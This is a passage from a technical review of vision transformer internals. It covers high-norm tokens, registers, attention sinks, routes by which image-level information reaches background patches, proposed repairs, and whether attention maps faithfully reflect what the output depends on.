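The small angles are weaker evidence than they appear because the tokens are so long. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by about $434 \times \sin 5.5° \approx 42$ in the direction perpendicular to one of them. That difference is nearly three quarters of the length of an ordinary token, so it could hold plenty of image-specific content.

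A few large coordinates can also hide variation from cosine similarity. Lappe and Giese explain the score of 0.9989 for the giant model's longest register this way, and say that layer norm scales those coordinates down before attention. Sun and colleagues describe almost the opposite effect, in which layer norm leaves the massive coordinates dominant and pushes the rest towards zero.

Layer norm's learned scale can reconcile these accounts. For example, two invented tokens from different images, (400, 20, 0) and (400, 0, 20), have a cosine similarity of 0.998. If we leave out the mean subtraction, layer norm first divides each token by its root mean square, giving about (1.73, 0.087, 0) and (1.73, 0, 0.087), which are just as similar. If the learned scale then multiplies the first coordinate by 0.01, the tokens become (0.017, 0.087, 0) and (0.017, 0, 0.087), and their similarity falls to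 0.04. Layer norm can therefore make its outputs for the two tokens nearly identical or clearly different, depending on the scale learned for the large coordinates. The key and value matrices can also give those coordinates little or no weight.

Probes show that the high-norm tokens contain image-specific information. In DINOv2 Large, probes on these tokens identified the correct ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, compared with about 0.1% expected from a token that is the same for every image, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Probes on the test-time register also reached 84.5%, compared with 83.1% for a trained register. The test-time register starts as zeros and belongs to no patch, so its information about the image must have come from other tokens through attention.

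Lappe and Giese found that when the CLS token in the giant model's last layer could attend only to registers, the output still carried information about the class. This test is less direct than a probe because the attention weights depend on the CLS token's query, so the output could vary somewhat with the image even if the registers were constant.

*YARD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces invented objects in captions by comparing a vision-language model's predictions with those of a deliberately impaired copy. The rate of invented objects was 19.7 when the impaired copy received test-time registers in place of patch tokens, and 21.7 when it received no visual tokens. The registers apparently add some information about the image, though the difference is small.

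### Two kinds of attention sink

Attention heads may differ in whether they use this information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink. A null sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head can add almost nothing by attending to it. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to it.

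A head that does nothing while attending mostly to one token must have a null sink. Suppose it puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight on the sink, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$. The sink's contribution is the output minus everyone else's contribution, so

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert v_s\rVert \leq \delta + \varepsilon V.$$

If the sink receives 90% of the attention weight, no value vector is longer than 10, and the output is no longer than 0.5, then the sink's value vector can be at most 1.7 long. The grass patch in the first section's invented image likewise receives high attention but has a short value vector.

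Fesser and colleagues found both null sinks and broadcast sinks in the giant DINOv2 model. The null sinks, whose values were less than a fifth of the usual length, were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and the broadcast sinks in the deeper layers. In the version with registers, most of the sinks moved to the registers, but both kinds remained.

They then changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the final patch tokens. Setting a null sink's value to zero did little, but giving it an ordinary value was disruptive. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero was disruptive, but replacing it with the value of a sink from another image had a much smaller effect. So most of what a broadcast sink contributes is the same for every image, at least in the heads they tested.

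Removing one kind of sink can create more of the other. Fesser and colleagues trained ViT-L networks with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method, and let each head scale down its own output. Null sinks disappeared, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. When they added a separate route for sharing information between tokens and penalized sharing it through attention, broadcast sinks fell to 0.53 per image. That network had the best segmentation scores of the four they compared, even though it had more broadcast sinks than the unmodified one. The number of sinks is therefore a poor measure of patch token quality.

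### Does the objective decide what the token does?

In both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, a single token seems to act as a constant bias and a store of information, even though the models have different pretraining objectives. In OpenCLIP, which is trained on captions, replacing the high-norm tokens with a constant doesn't reduce zero-shot accuracy, yet Baxevanakis and colleagues could predict the image's class better from such tokens than from ordinary ones. DINOv2, which is trained by self-distillation, has informative registers that can also be replaced by a constant in classification. The tested outputs of both models depend mainly on the bias.

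The need for a bias probably comes from attention itself, because the weights must sum to one even when a head has nothing useful to add. Language models develop similar constants even though their objective is very different. But the details may not carry over to vision transformers, since *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that sinks arise through different mechanisms in different architectures.

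Results for MAE and diffusion transformers suggest that the objective may instead influence which tokens can become sinks and how much image-level information they collect. This is an inference from networks that also differ in data, size and architecture. A proper test would train matched networks with different objectives, probe their sinks, and then replace the sinks with averages while measuring performance on both dense tasks and classification.

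The register neurons explain why these tokens have high norms, but not how information gets into them. One possible source is attention to the CLS token. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) reports that this attention rises in the affected patches before their norms do.

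## How image-level information enters background patches

If the token for a patch of sky holds information about an aircraft elsewhere in the picture, that information must have arrived through attention. It could have come from the patches that show the aircraft, or from the CLS token, which gathers information from all the patches.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that image-level training targets and unrestricted attention lead a network to spread semantic information about the object over the many background patches. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* that background patches take this information directly from the CLS token.

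### Patch scores and the Point-in-Box test

Shi and colleagues measure how closely each final patch token resembles the network's summary of the image with a patch score, the cosine similarity between the two. The summary is the CLS token in a vision transformer. Convolutional networks have no CLS token, so the summary is the average of their final features over all positions.

The Point-in-Box score uses ImageNet validation images with one annotated object. It is the percentage of images in which the patch with the highest patch score lies inside the object's bounding box. The table compares vision transformers with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks:

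| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | – |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Registers remove high-norm patch tokens, but here they lowered the score slightly. The first DINO has no high-norm tokens and still scored far below its ResNet counterpart. Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are only a late symptom, seen in larger models, of a more general problem.

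However, the gap between the two architectures partly follows from the definition of the Point-in-Box score. A ResNet's summary is an average of its patch features, so it tends to resemble the strongest of them, whereas a loss on the CLS token doesn't require that token to resemble any patch. A patch picked at random would score the average share of the image that the boxes cover, so a score near 40 doesn't necessarily mean that the best-matching patch falls outside the object more often than chance. The original DINO's attention maps and patch similarities also locate objects very well, so a low score doesn't imply that a model's patch tokens are poor indicators of where objects are.

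A masking test on a label-trained ViT-B/16 gives better evidence. Shi and colleagues hid the highest-scoring patches in the input image and classified it again. Accuracy did not fall even when they hid more than half of the patches, and at some settings it rose by about a point. Hiding the lowest-scoring patches instead cut accuracy by up to 60%. The high-scoring patches have the tokens that most resemble the vector that encodes the class, but their pixels evidently contribute little to the classification, so the image-level information in those tokens must come from elsewhere in the image.

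The test doesn't show whether the network needs those tokens as storage. If the masking blanks out a patch's pixels but leaves its token in the sequence, the token can still collect information from the rest of the image and pass it on.

Shi and colleagues also tracked the Point-in-Box score during training. It stayed between about 42 and 44 while classification accuracy rose, and they infer that information spreads into the background from the beginning. But we would also expect a flat curve if the score were close to chance throughout. Their plot of patch scores is more convincing on this point, since most of the highest-scoring patches in the trained network are in the background.

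### Larger patches and windowed attention

The proposed explanation is that an image-level target doesn't specify which patches should hold the object's meaning, and long-range attention lets the network store it in any patch. Shi and colleagues tested each part of this explanation by changing the architecture.

Training a ViT-B with patches of 28 × 28 pixels instead of 16 × 16 reduced the share of background patches by about 10%. The Point-in-Box score rose from 44 to 52, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. This is weak evidence about supervision, because both networks had the same image-level target. The change also cut the number of patches from 196 to 64, and a larger patch is more likely to overlap the object. Adding a patch loss while keeping the architecture fixed would be a more direct test.

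The experiment on attention is cleaner. In a ViT-S, they restricted some or all layers to windowed attention, in which a patch can attend only to patches in the same small window:

| Layers with windowed attention | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9 | 59.8 |

Shortening the range of attention raised the score, but most of the gain came with a loss of more than eight points of accuracy. Restricting attention in only a few layers had little effect on either accuracy or the score.

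### LaSt-ViT

Shi and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves attention between patches alone and changes how the network forms its summary. LaSt-ViT (LazyStrike ViT) replaces the usual CLS output with an average over selected patches, and selects them separately for each coordinate of the token:

1. Treat the coordinates of patch token $x_i$ as a signal and smooth it, by taking a Fourier transform along the coordinates, damping the high frequencies and transforming back. Call the result $\hat x_i$.
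2. Score coordinate $j$ of patch $i$ by how little the smoothing changed it, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero:
$$S_{ij} = \frac{\hat x_{ij}}{|\hat x_{ij} - x_{ij}| + \varepsilon}$$
3. For each coordinate $j$, average $x_{ij}$ over the $K$ patches with the highest scores.

The rationale is that foreground tokens vary less from one coordinate to the next than background tokens do. This assumption is hard to justify for an ordinary transformer, where the order of the coordinates is arbitrary. Shuffling the coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weights, changes the Fourier transforms of the tokens but not the network's behaviour. A network trained with this kind of pooling might learn an order that suits the pooling.

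The ablation suggests that selecting patches matters much more than smoothing. These are results for a ViT-B/16 trained on captions, with segmentation done by matching patch tokens to the text vectors of class names:

| How the summary is formed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation, VOC (% overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8 | 10.7 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3 | 13.5 |
| Largest value in each coordinate | 53.1 | 71.9 |
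| LaSt-ViT, $K$ = 1 | 53.5 | 72.7 |
| LaSt-ViT, $K$ = 98 | 56.2 | 75.9 |

Taking the largest value in each coordinate gives most of the improvement. LaSt-ViT works similarly, since $S_{ij}$ is negative whenever $\hat x_{ij}$ is, so its selection favours positive values. Unlike taking the largest value, it keeps classification accuracy. Sending gradient directly to every patch token isn't enough to improve segmentation much, since averaging all the patches also does this and barely helps.

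LaSt-ViT removed the high-norm tokens from a label-trained network and raised DINO's Point-in-Box score from about 45 to 69.7. Part of that rise follows directly from the method, because the summary now consists of patch coordinates, as in a ResNet. This affects the object discovery results less. In a label-trained ViT-B/32, the share of objects found in VOC 2007 was 15.3% with average pooling and 32.1% with LaSt-ViT at $K$ = 7. With DINO, LaSt-ViT reached 64.4%, compared with 61.9% for LOST on the unmodified network.

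### Attention from patches to the CLS token

Ma and colleagues looked for the other route in DINOv2 Large, which has 24 layers, numbered here from 0. In 100 images with hand-drawn outlines, they identified background patches that received more of the CLS token's final attention than any foreground patch. They call these rogue tokens. They selected them by attention, not norm, but the rogue tokens' average norm was still 523, compared with 57 for foreground patches and 54 for the rest of the background.

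In the middle of the network, these patches began to attend strongly to the CLS token, with the attention weight rising from layer 13 to a peak of 0.40 in layer 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, where Jiang and colleagues had found the jump in the MLP. The CLS token's attention became concentrated on them only around layers 18 to 20. These changes happened in the same order in the giant DINOv2 model and in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, though the pattern was fainter in OpenCLIP.

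The order alone doesn't establish a cause. A plain patch might attend to the CLS token because few other keys match its query, and might separately activate register neurons two layers later. Ma and colleagues therefore capped the attention weight $A_{iC}$ from each patch $i$ to the CLS token at a maximum $\Omega$, in every layer, and shared out the excess among the other tokens in proportion to their weights:

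$$\tilde A_{iC} = \min(A_{iC}, \Omega), \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{1-\tilde A_{iC}}{1-A_{iC}} \quad \text{for } j \neq C$$

For example, suppose a patch puts 0.4 of its attention on the CLS token and 0.6 on patches. A cap of 0.1 multiplies each of its weights on patches by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The cap doesn't directly change where the CLS token attends. The table shows the average norm of the rogue tokens under each cap, with the foreground patches for comparison:

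| Cap | DINOv2 Large | DINOv2 giant | OpenCLIP Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523.0 | 478.4 | 108.8 |
| 0.3 | 354.3 | 308.2 | 105.5 |
| 0.2 | 288.8 | 228.5 | 102.0 |
| 0.1 | 173.1 | 119.1 | 96.7 |
| 0 | 124.1 | 53.1 | 89.2 |
| Foreground patches at cap 0 | 51.3 | 49.5 | 24.1 |

The steady decline is strong evidence that attention to the CLS token helps cause high norms in DINOv2. In the Large model, the share of the CLS token's attention that went to these patches also fell, from 28.6% to 11.5%. In OpenCLIP, complete blocking lowered the norms by only 18%, so most of the effect there must have another cause.

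### Why high norms survive complete blocking

With a cap of 0 in every layer, no information from the CLS token can reach a patch, either directly or through other patches. The high norms that remain in DINOv2 Large and OpenCLIP must therefore come from attention between patches and from the MLPs. Register neurons are the obvious candidate, since a plain patch could activate them without any information from the CLS token. Silencing these neurons and blocking attention to the CLS token in the same model would show how much each contributes.

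Ma and colleagues instead say that pretraining with the route open embeds the problem in the weights, so blocking the route later can't undo it. The register neurons are compatible with this explanation because they are part of those weights. But it doesn't explain why the giant DINOv2 model, which was also trained with the route open, returned almost to normal after the route was blocked.

It is also unclear whether the image-specific content of the CLS token matters, or only the presence of a token that patches can attend to, because blocking removes both. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) show how much this distinction can matter. When they set the CLS token to zero after every layer of DINOv2 Small, the overlap score for segmentation with a linear probe fell from 70.8 to 33.7. In the version with registers,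 it fell by only 0.7 points. For the Base models, the drops were 25.9 points without registers and 0.0 with them.

These results may overstate how much patches without registers depend on what the CLS token contains, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything the network met in training. When Parodi and colleagues set the registers to zero, segmentation scores fell by 9.6 points in DINOv2 Small and 30.9 in DINOv3 Small. When they replaced the registers with averages, with random noise of the same mean and variance, or with registers from other images, every score stayed within about one point of the original, so the patches needed plausible registers but not ones from the same image.

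Much of the 37-point drop after zeroing the CLS token is also probably damage from the zeros rather than the effect of losing the token's information. Ma and colleagues blocked patches from attending to the CLS token, which also removes everything they could get from it, yet results on dense tasks improved. Blocked patches attend to other tokens instead, whereas after zeroing they continue to attend to a damaged one. However, the two studies used different model sizes and tasks. Replacing the CLS token with its average and measuring both segmentation and patch norms would settle whether the zeros caused the drop.

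### A bound on how quickly patches align

Ma and colleagues also prove that repeated attention to the CLS token makes patch tokens resemble it, in a simplified network. The network has residual connections and attention but no MLPs, layer norms or learned value matrices, and the CLS token keeps its direction and doubles in length at each layer. Write $c$ for the CLS token and $z_i$ for the token of patch $i$, with a prime for their values one layer later:

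$$c' = 2c, \qquad z'_i = z_i + A_{iC}\,c + \sum_j A_{ij}\,z_j$$

Let $e_i = z_i - c$ be the difference between patch $i$ and the CLS token. Because the attention weights sum to one, subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$e'_i = e_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\,e_j.$$

Now suppose every patch puts at least $\varepsilon$ of its attention on the CLS token. The weights in the sum then add up to at most $1-\varepsilon$, so the longest difference grows by a factor of at most $2-\varepsilon$ per layer while the CLS token grows by 2. If $\rho$ is the longest difference divided by the length of the CLS token,

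$$\rho' \leq \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho.$$

Suppose a patch token starts at (0, 1) and a CLS token at (1, 0), and the patch puts 0.4 of its attention on the CLS token and 0.6 on itself. After one layer, the patch is (0.4, 1.6) and the CLS token is (2, 0). Their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to 0.24, and $\rho$ has fallen from 1.41 to 1.13, a factor of 0.8. After ten layers, the similarity is 0.99. With a constant weight of 0.05 on the CLS token, the change is much slower, and under the bound up to 54% of the initial $\rho$ can remain after 24 layers.

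This argument makes gradual mixing plausible but doesn't explain high-norm tokens. It applies to every patch, whereas only a few become high-norm. It also implies that patch norms approach the norm of the CLS token, which doesn't explain why a few patches have much larger norms than the rest. Ma and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The theorem more closely resembles the decline that Gram anchoring counters, in which many patches drift towards the CLS token, although that drift happened over training steps, not layers.

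### Masking, surgery and fine-tuning

Ma and colleagues tested three ways to repair a trained model. All three block attention from patches to the CLS token at inference. *Masking* does only this, without changing the weights.

*Surgery* also edits the value vectors of the patches in a few middle layers. Using 500 images, it finds columns of each head's value matrix that consistently contribute a lot to the CLS token's value vector. It scales these columns to length one, collects up to three of them per head in a matrix $D$, and changes each patch's value vector $v$ to

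$$\tilde v = v - \alpha D\,[D^\top v]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative numbers to zero. With a single direction, $\alpha = 1$ would delete the component along it. The chosen values were 2.0 for DINOv2 Large, 3.8 for the giant model and 7.0 for OpenCLIP, so the edit reverses components instead of just removing them. In OpenCLIP, which uses at most one direction per head, a component of 1 becomes −6. The same columns stood out across images, which suggests that surgery may act largely on a constant part of the CLS token and not on information about the particular image.

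*Fine-tuning* retrains the whole image network with a penalty on the excess kurtosis of attention from patches to the CLS token. For weights $A_{iC}$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this is the average of $(A_{iC}-\mu)^4/\sigma^4$ minus 3. It is large when a few patches attend to the CLS token far more than the others do, regardless of the total amount of attention. For example, if one patch out of 256 differs from otherwise identical ones, the excess kurtosis is about 251 whether that patch's weight is 0.4 or 0.1. For DINOv2 Large, a second term keeps the CLS output close to that of the original model, and training took only 1,000 steps.

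The table shows two tests on DINOv2. The first, object discovery, uses TokenCut to group similar patch tokens. The second, in the last two columns, measures how well the CLS token's attention map matches the object's outline.

| Version | Objects found, VOC 2007, Large (%) | Same, giant (%) | Attention map overlap, Large (%) | Same, giant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 47.4 |
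| Trained registers | 65.6 | 64.8 | 52.0 | 61.4 |
| Test-time register | 64.6 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 50.5 |
| Masking | 61.7 | 62.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 |
| Surgery | 66.3 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 68.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.7 | – | 64.8 | – |

The masking results are the most informative because masking has nothing to tune. On object discovery, masking helped the giant model a lot and the Large model only a little, in line with how much it lowered each model's norms. Surgery and fine-tuning found objects about as well as registers did. Differences of a point or less mean little because the researchers chose the best TokenCut settings separately for each method and dataset.

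OpenCLIP fits the pattern less well. Masking raised the overlap score for zero-shot segmentation on VOC 2012 from 33.4 to 40.5, while the test-time register raised it only to 35.1. Masking had hardly reduced the norms, so blocking the CLS token evidently improves patch tokens in some way that norms don't capture. Surgery was better than masking on two of six segmentation datasets and worse on four. Fine-tuning was best on all six, with 45.1 on VOC 2012, but it also involved 19,540 more training steps on captioned images. No run continued training without the penalty, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

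All of these tests concern dense tasks or attention maps. They don't show what the repairs cost in classification.

### What the accounts predict for MAE and DINO

The two explanations are partly compatible, because Shi and colleagues describe what training rewards, while Ma and colleagues describe a path that information takes through the trained network. An image-level loss could be why patches learn to attend to the CLS token.

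Both explanations predict little image-level information in MAE's background patches. If Shi and colleagues are right, a loss with a separate target for each hidden patch gives the model less opportunity to use the background as a shortcut. If Ma and colleagues are right, patches may attend to MAE's CLS token but would get little image-level information from it, because the pixel loss doesn't train that token to summarise the image. MAE's lack of high-norm tokens therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

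The first DINO has no high-norm tokens, which is a problem for both accounts because it has an image-level loss and its patches are free to attend to the CLS token. Shi and colleagues suggest that its small crops act as a kind of local supervision, but DINOv2 also trains on small crops, and its larger models do have high-norm tokens. Ma and colleagues' account could still hold if DINO's patches attend only weakly to the CLS token, which could be tested by running the released model on a few hundred images. If they attend to it strongly, something else is needed to turn that attention into high norms, perhaps register neurons that develop only in larger models or longer training.

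### Training without the route

Shi and colleagues trained LaSt-ViT from scratch both with labels and with DINO's loss, though their main CLIP results come from fine-tuning released models. Ma and colleagues only repaired models that were already trained. They expect that restricting the route throughout pretraining would produce much better patch tokens, but they did not test this because of the cost.

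An earlier experiment comes close to such a test. CaiT, a 2021 architecture, processes the patches without a CLS token until the final two layers, where the CLS token attends to the patches but they never attend to it. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, trained CaiT from scratch at ViT-L size with DINOv2's losses. The table compares it with a standard network and with their own design, which gives CLS and patch tokens partly separate weights. The models in the lower half also have an attention bias, the extra learned key and value that reduce high-norm tokens.

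| Network | Image class (% correct) | Segmentation, ADE20K | Segmentation, Cityscapes | Object detection, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.3 | 45.7 | 64.2 | 45.6 |
| CaiT | 84.0 | 43.5 | 63.7 | 43.1 |
| Separate weights | 85.3 | 47.3 | 66.6 | 46.8 |
| Standard, attention bias | 85.4 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 46.0 |
| CaiT, attention bias | 85.2 | 45.3 | 65.7 | 46.8 |
| Separate weights, attention bias | 85.2 | 48.4 | 67.4 | 48.2 |

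CaiT without the bias was worse than the standard network on every task, including three depth benchmarks not shown here, and its results with the bias were mixed. This suggests that closing the route would not by itself produce much better patch tokens. The evidence isn't decisive, because CaiT also gives the CLS token only two layers to gather information. A fairer test would keep the CLS token in every layer and block attention in only one direction.

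The attention bias improved object detection by 3.7 points in CaiT but only 0.4 in the standard network. This is likely because patches need something to attend to when no other patch is useful, and the CLS token normally serves that purpose. If so, models that block attention to the CLS token during pretraining should probably have registers or an attention bias.

### Separate weights for CLS and patch tokens

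In Marouani and colleagues' own design, the CLS token and patch tokens can still attend to each other. Layer norm already separates the two kinds of token before attention in standard networks, and they reasoned that separate weights would make this easier. They gave the CLS token its own normalisation layers throughout the network, and its own query, key and value matrices in the first third of the layers. This increases the parameter count by 8% but adds no computation.

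They added the separate components in steps, always with the attention bias. Separate normalisation raised the average segmentation score from 64.5 to 65.6 with only 0.05% more parameters. Adding separate query, key and value matrices raised it to 66.6, but those matrices without separate normalisation gave only 64.7. Separate MLPs did not help. Separating whole layers improved segmentation in the first half of the network and made no difference in the second half, although high-norm tokens appear late. Separate weights also helped about as much in a network with four registers (ADE20K rose from 45.6 to 47.5) as in one without. They therefore seem to fix a problem other than high-norm tokens.

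The training objective still limits how much separate weights help. In networks trained with labels using DeiT-III's method, separate weights improved segmentation in ViT-B but not in ViT-L. With or without separate weights, segmentation performance on VOC peaked midway through training and then fell sharply, which Marouani and colleagues attribute to the lack of a patch loss.

Another option is to give image-level information more room. *Thicker and Quicker* (Fuller, Yassin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the CLS token with a "Jumbo" token several times as wide as a patch token. The network splits this token into pieces of normal width for attention, then rejoins them and processes the result with a separate MLP. Networks trained this way had fewer high-norm tokens than networks with 16 registers, and the ViT-B version scored 44.4 on ADE20K segmentation, compared with 42.5.

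The width of the global token seems to matter more here than separate weights. On a version of ImageNet with 10,450 classes, a ViT-S with registers reached 41.5% accuracy. Giving the CLS and register tokens their own MLP left this unchanged, while the wider Jumbo token raised it to 44.6%. The Jumbo token also helped a ViT-B trained as an MAE, a masked objective with no image-level loss, where linear-probe accuracy on the image's class rose from 68.1% to 73.0%. However, a probe on the whole Jumbo token has three times as many inputs, which could account for part of the gain.

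## Whether attention maps show which patches the output depends on

An attention map explains the output only if the content of the CLS token comes from the patches in roughly the proportions the map shows. Caron and colleagues made it popular to read a bright patch as evidence that the output depends on that patch, using DINO's object-shaped maps. Registers have since made the maps of larger models cleaner, but the same condition applies to them.

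Lappe and Giese call this the patch integration assumption. For one attention head in the last layer of a model with registers, leaving out the CLS token's attention to itself, the output is

$$o_{\mathrm{cls}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{p} \; + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{r}$$

where $a_i$ is the CLS token's attention weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ is that token's value vector. An attention map shows only the weights in the first sum. It can mislead if some value vectors are much shorter than others, like that of the grass patch in the first section's invented image, or if a patch token holds content from elsewhere in the image. Registers were meant to fix the second problem, but they also add the term $r$, which the map leaves out completely.

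### Patch-only outputs in four sizes of DINOv2

Lappe and Giese tested how much $r$ matters in the Small, Base, Large and giant versions of DINOv2 with registers. The CLS token's last-layer attention went mainly to patches in the two smaller models, but more of it went to registers in the two larger ones. In the giant model, the split varied a lot between images, and for some images almost none of the attention went to patches.

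High attention to registers would make attention maps only slightly less reliable if the registers' value vectors were short or repeated what the patches already contribute. To check, Lappe and Giese set the last layer's attention weights on registers to zero and used CKA to compare the resulting patch-only output, $p$, with the full output. The two agreed almost perfectly in the Small and Base models. Agreement was lower in larger models, and in the giant model a register-only output was closer to the full output than $p$ was.

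They also built a classifier from the full outputs, using one training image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and applied it to patch-only outputs of new images. Even its top-five accuracy was low for the Large and giant models. Some of that loss may occur because removing $r$ shifts every output away from those the classifier was built on. A constant shift can't affect CKA, which subtracts the average output first. The two tests agree despite having different weaknesses, so the result for large models is fairly convincing.

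One image shows how far apart the map and the output can be. The giant model's attention map is clean, but the cosine similarity between the patch-only output and the full output is −0.0092. This doesn't quite mean that the patches had no effect. Since

$$p \cdot (p + r) = \lVert p \rVert^2 + p \cdot r,$$

a value near zero means either that $p$ is much shorter than $r$ and roughly perpendicular to it, or that $r$ cancels $p$ along $p$'s own direction. In both cases, the weights on the patches say almost nothing about the direction of the final output. Lappe and Giese note that not every image shows a mismatch this large.

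### A clean map that points at the wrong patch

Consider an invented photograph of a boat, with three patches and one register. The first coordinate of each value vector is what the token adds to the "boat" score:

| Token | Attention weight from CLS | Value vector | Contribution to "boat" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.20 | (0.5, 1) | 0.10 |
| Water | 0.05 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Sky | 0.05 | (0, 1) | 0 |
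| Register | 0.70 | (4, 0) | 2.80 |

The register contributes 2.80 of the total score of 2.90, but anyone inspecting the attention map would conclude that the network recognises boats from the patches that show them. The map has no artifacts and is four times as bright on the boat as on the water.

Suppose that in an earlier layer the register collected 90% of its content from the water and 10% from the boat. Then the water accounts for 0.9 × 2.80 = 2.52 of the score, or 87%, and the boat for only 0.38. This network would probably fail on a photo of a boat on a trailer, and a reader could not tell this from the map.

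### The CLS token's residual connection

Models without registers can have the same problem because the CLS token can itself act as a register. Attention adds its output to the CLS token's existing vector, so after the last attention step the token is

$$z'_{\mathrm{cls}} = z_{\mathrm{cls}} + a_{\mathrm{cls}} v_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i.$$

If $z_{\mathrm{cls}}$ already contains the network's summary of the image, the last layer only has to make small corrections, and its attention map shows where those corrections came from.

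Lappe and Giese found this in the original giant DINOv2, which has no registers. The vector carried forward was much longer than the patches' contribution, and the CLS token's direction barely changed in the last layer. In the three smaller models, the CLS token's direction changed sharply in that layer. Length alone is weak evidence, since a long vector could be the same for every image, but they also found using CKA that patch-only outputs represented the full output poorly in the larger models.

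Their explanation is that very large networks have more capacity than the training task needs and finish the image-level summary before the last layer. They recommend building future models without registers and without a CLS token in the hidden layers. That could reduce performance. CaiT, which also keeps the CLS token out of most layers, did worse than a standard network in Marouani and colleagues' comparison when neither had an attention bias.

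### Replacing registers and patches

The most direct way to find out what an output depends on is to change part of the network's computation. Parodi and colleagues replaced tokens after every layer of Small and Base DINO models and measured the effect on several tasks. As with segmentation, setting registers to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy far more than giving them plausible values did. The table shows accuracy for the Small models, measured with a linear probe on the CLS token:

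| Change | DINOv2 with registers (%) | DINOv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Four random patches set to zero | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| All four registers set to zero | 48.4 | 25.4 |
| Registers replaced by their averages | 67.0 | 62.1 |
| Registers taken from other images | 67.8 | 62.0 |

*How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers* (Parodi and Segado, 2026), an earlier account of these experiments, called registers "load-bearing" and advised including them in features. The later controls don't support that advice for these tasks, because the network works equally well with registers taken from a different image.

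Two of the other comparisons are less informative than they look. When the researchers replaced the CLS token with zeros or with its average, accuracy fell to 0.1%, but it was bound to fall because the probe then received the same vector for every image. We also can't learn much about the patches as a group from zeroing four out of about 200, since their neighbours hold much of the same information.

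The experiments also show that attention is a poor measure of information transfer. In the last layer of DINOv3 Small, 29.1% of the CLS token's attention goes to registers, including 21.1% to a single register. A probe on that register identifies the image's class only 3.0% of the time, compared with 50.1% for a probe on one of the three registers that share the remaining 8%. Attention to registers also grows from the middle layers onwards, several layers before a probe can predict the class well from any token.

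These results seem to conflict with Lappe and Giese's claim that registers dominate the giant model's output. Parodi and colleagues tested only the two smaller sizes, but Sun and colleagues fixed all four of the giant model's registers at their average values, and accuracy did not drop.

A possible explanation is that $r$ can vary between images even when the registers don't, because the attention weights on them still depend on the CLS token's query. If so, the map still doesn't account for the output, but the evidence for the class didn't have to be stored in the registers. Repeating the CKA test on the giant model with averaged registers would show how much of the disagreement remains.

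### Comparing maps across pretraining objectives

Most comparisons between objectives measure whether a map falls on the object. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, averaged the last layer's attention maps over heads, split each at its mean into foreground and background, and compared the result with hand-drawn outlines. All four networks were ViT-L:

| Training | Overlap, ImageNet images (%) | Overlap, Pascal VOC (%) |
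|---|---|---|
| Labels (DeiT III) | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| Captions (CLIP) | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| DINOv2 | 52.4 | 52.8 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 53.7 | 55.5 |

In the network with the best maps, Lappe and Giese's patch-only outputs classified images poorly. Overlap with the object is therefore a bad substitute for faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the output depends on. In the boat example, a faithful map would highlight the water and score worse on overlap than the misleading map.

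Nozawa and colleagues also propose a training loss that ties attention to output more closely. They pick a random box in the image and keep only the 5 of 16 last-layer heads that attend to it most. The output from the full image must match the teacher's output for a crop of the box alone. A second loss does the same for the area outside the box. Together, the losses raised overlap on ImageNet images from 63.7% to 67.3% in networks trained from scratch, while classification performance fell slightly. These losses should penalize a head that attends to one region but passes on content from another, so they might make attention maps more faithful as well as tidier, but the researchers did not test whether the maps became more faithful.

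Attribution methods go further than attention maps by assigning each pixel or patch a share of a particular class score. A self-supervised network needs a classifier trained on its frozen features before it can produce class scores. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found that how this classifier is trained affects the attributions more than the pretraining objective does. They arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell in the correct cell. Changing only the loss used to train a linear classifier raised this share from 52% to 92% for DINO, from 50% to 80% for MoCo v2 and from 19% to 51% for CLIP. These networks were ResNets, and the attribution method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network, dividing up the class score at each layer.

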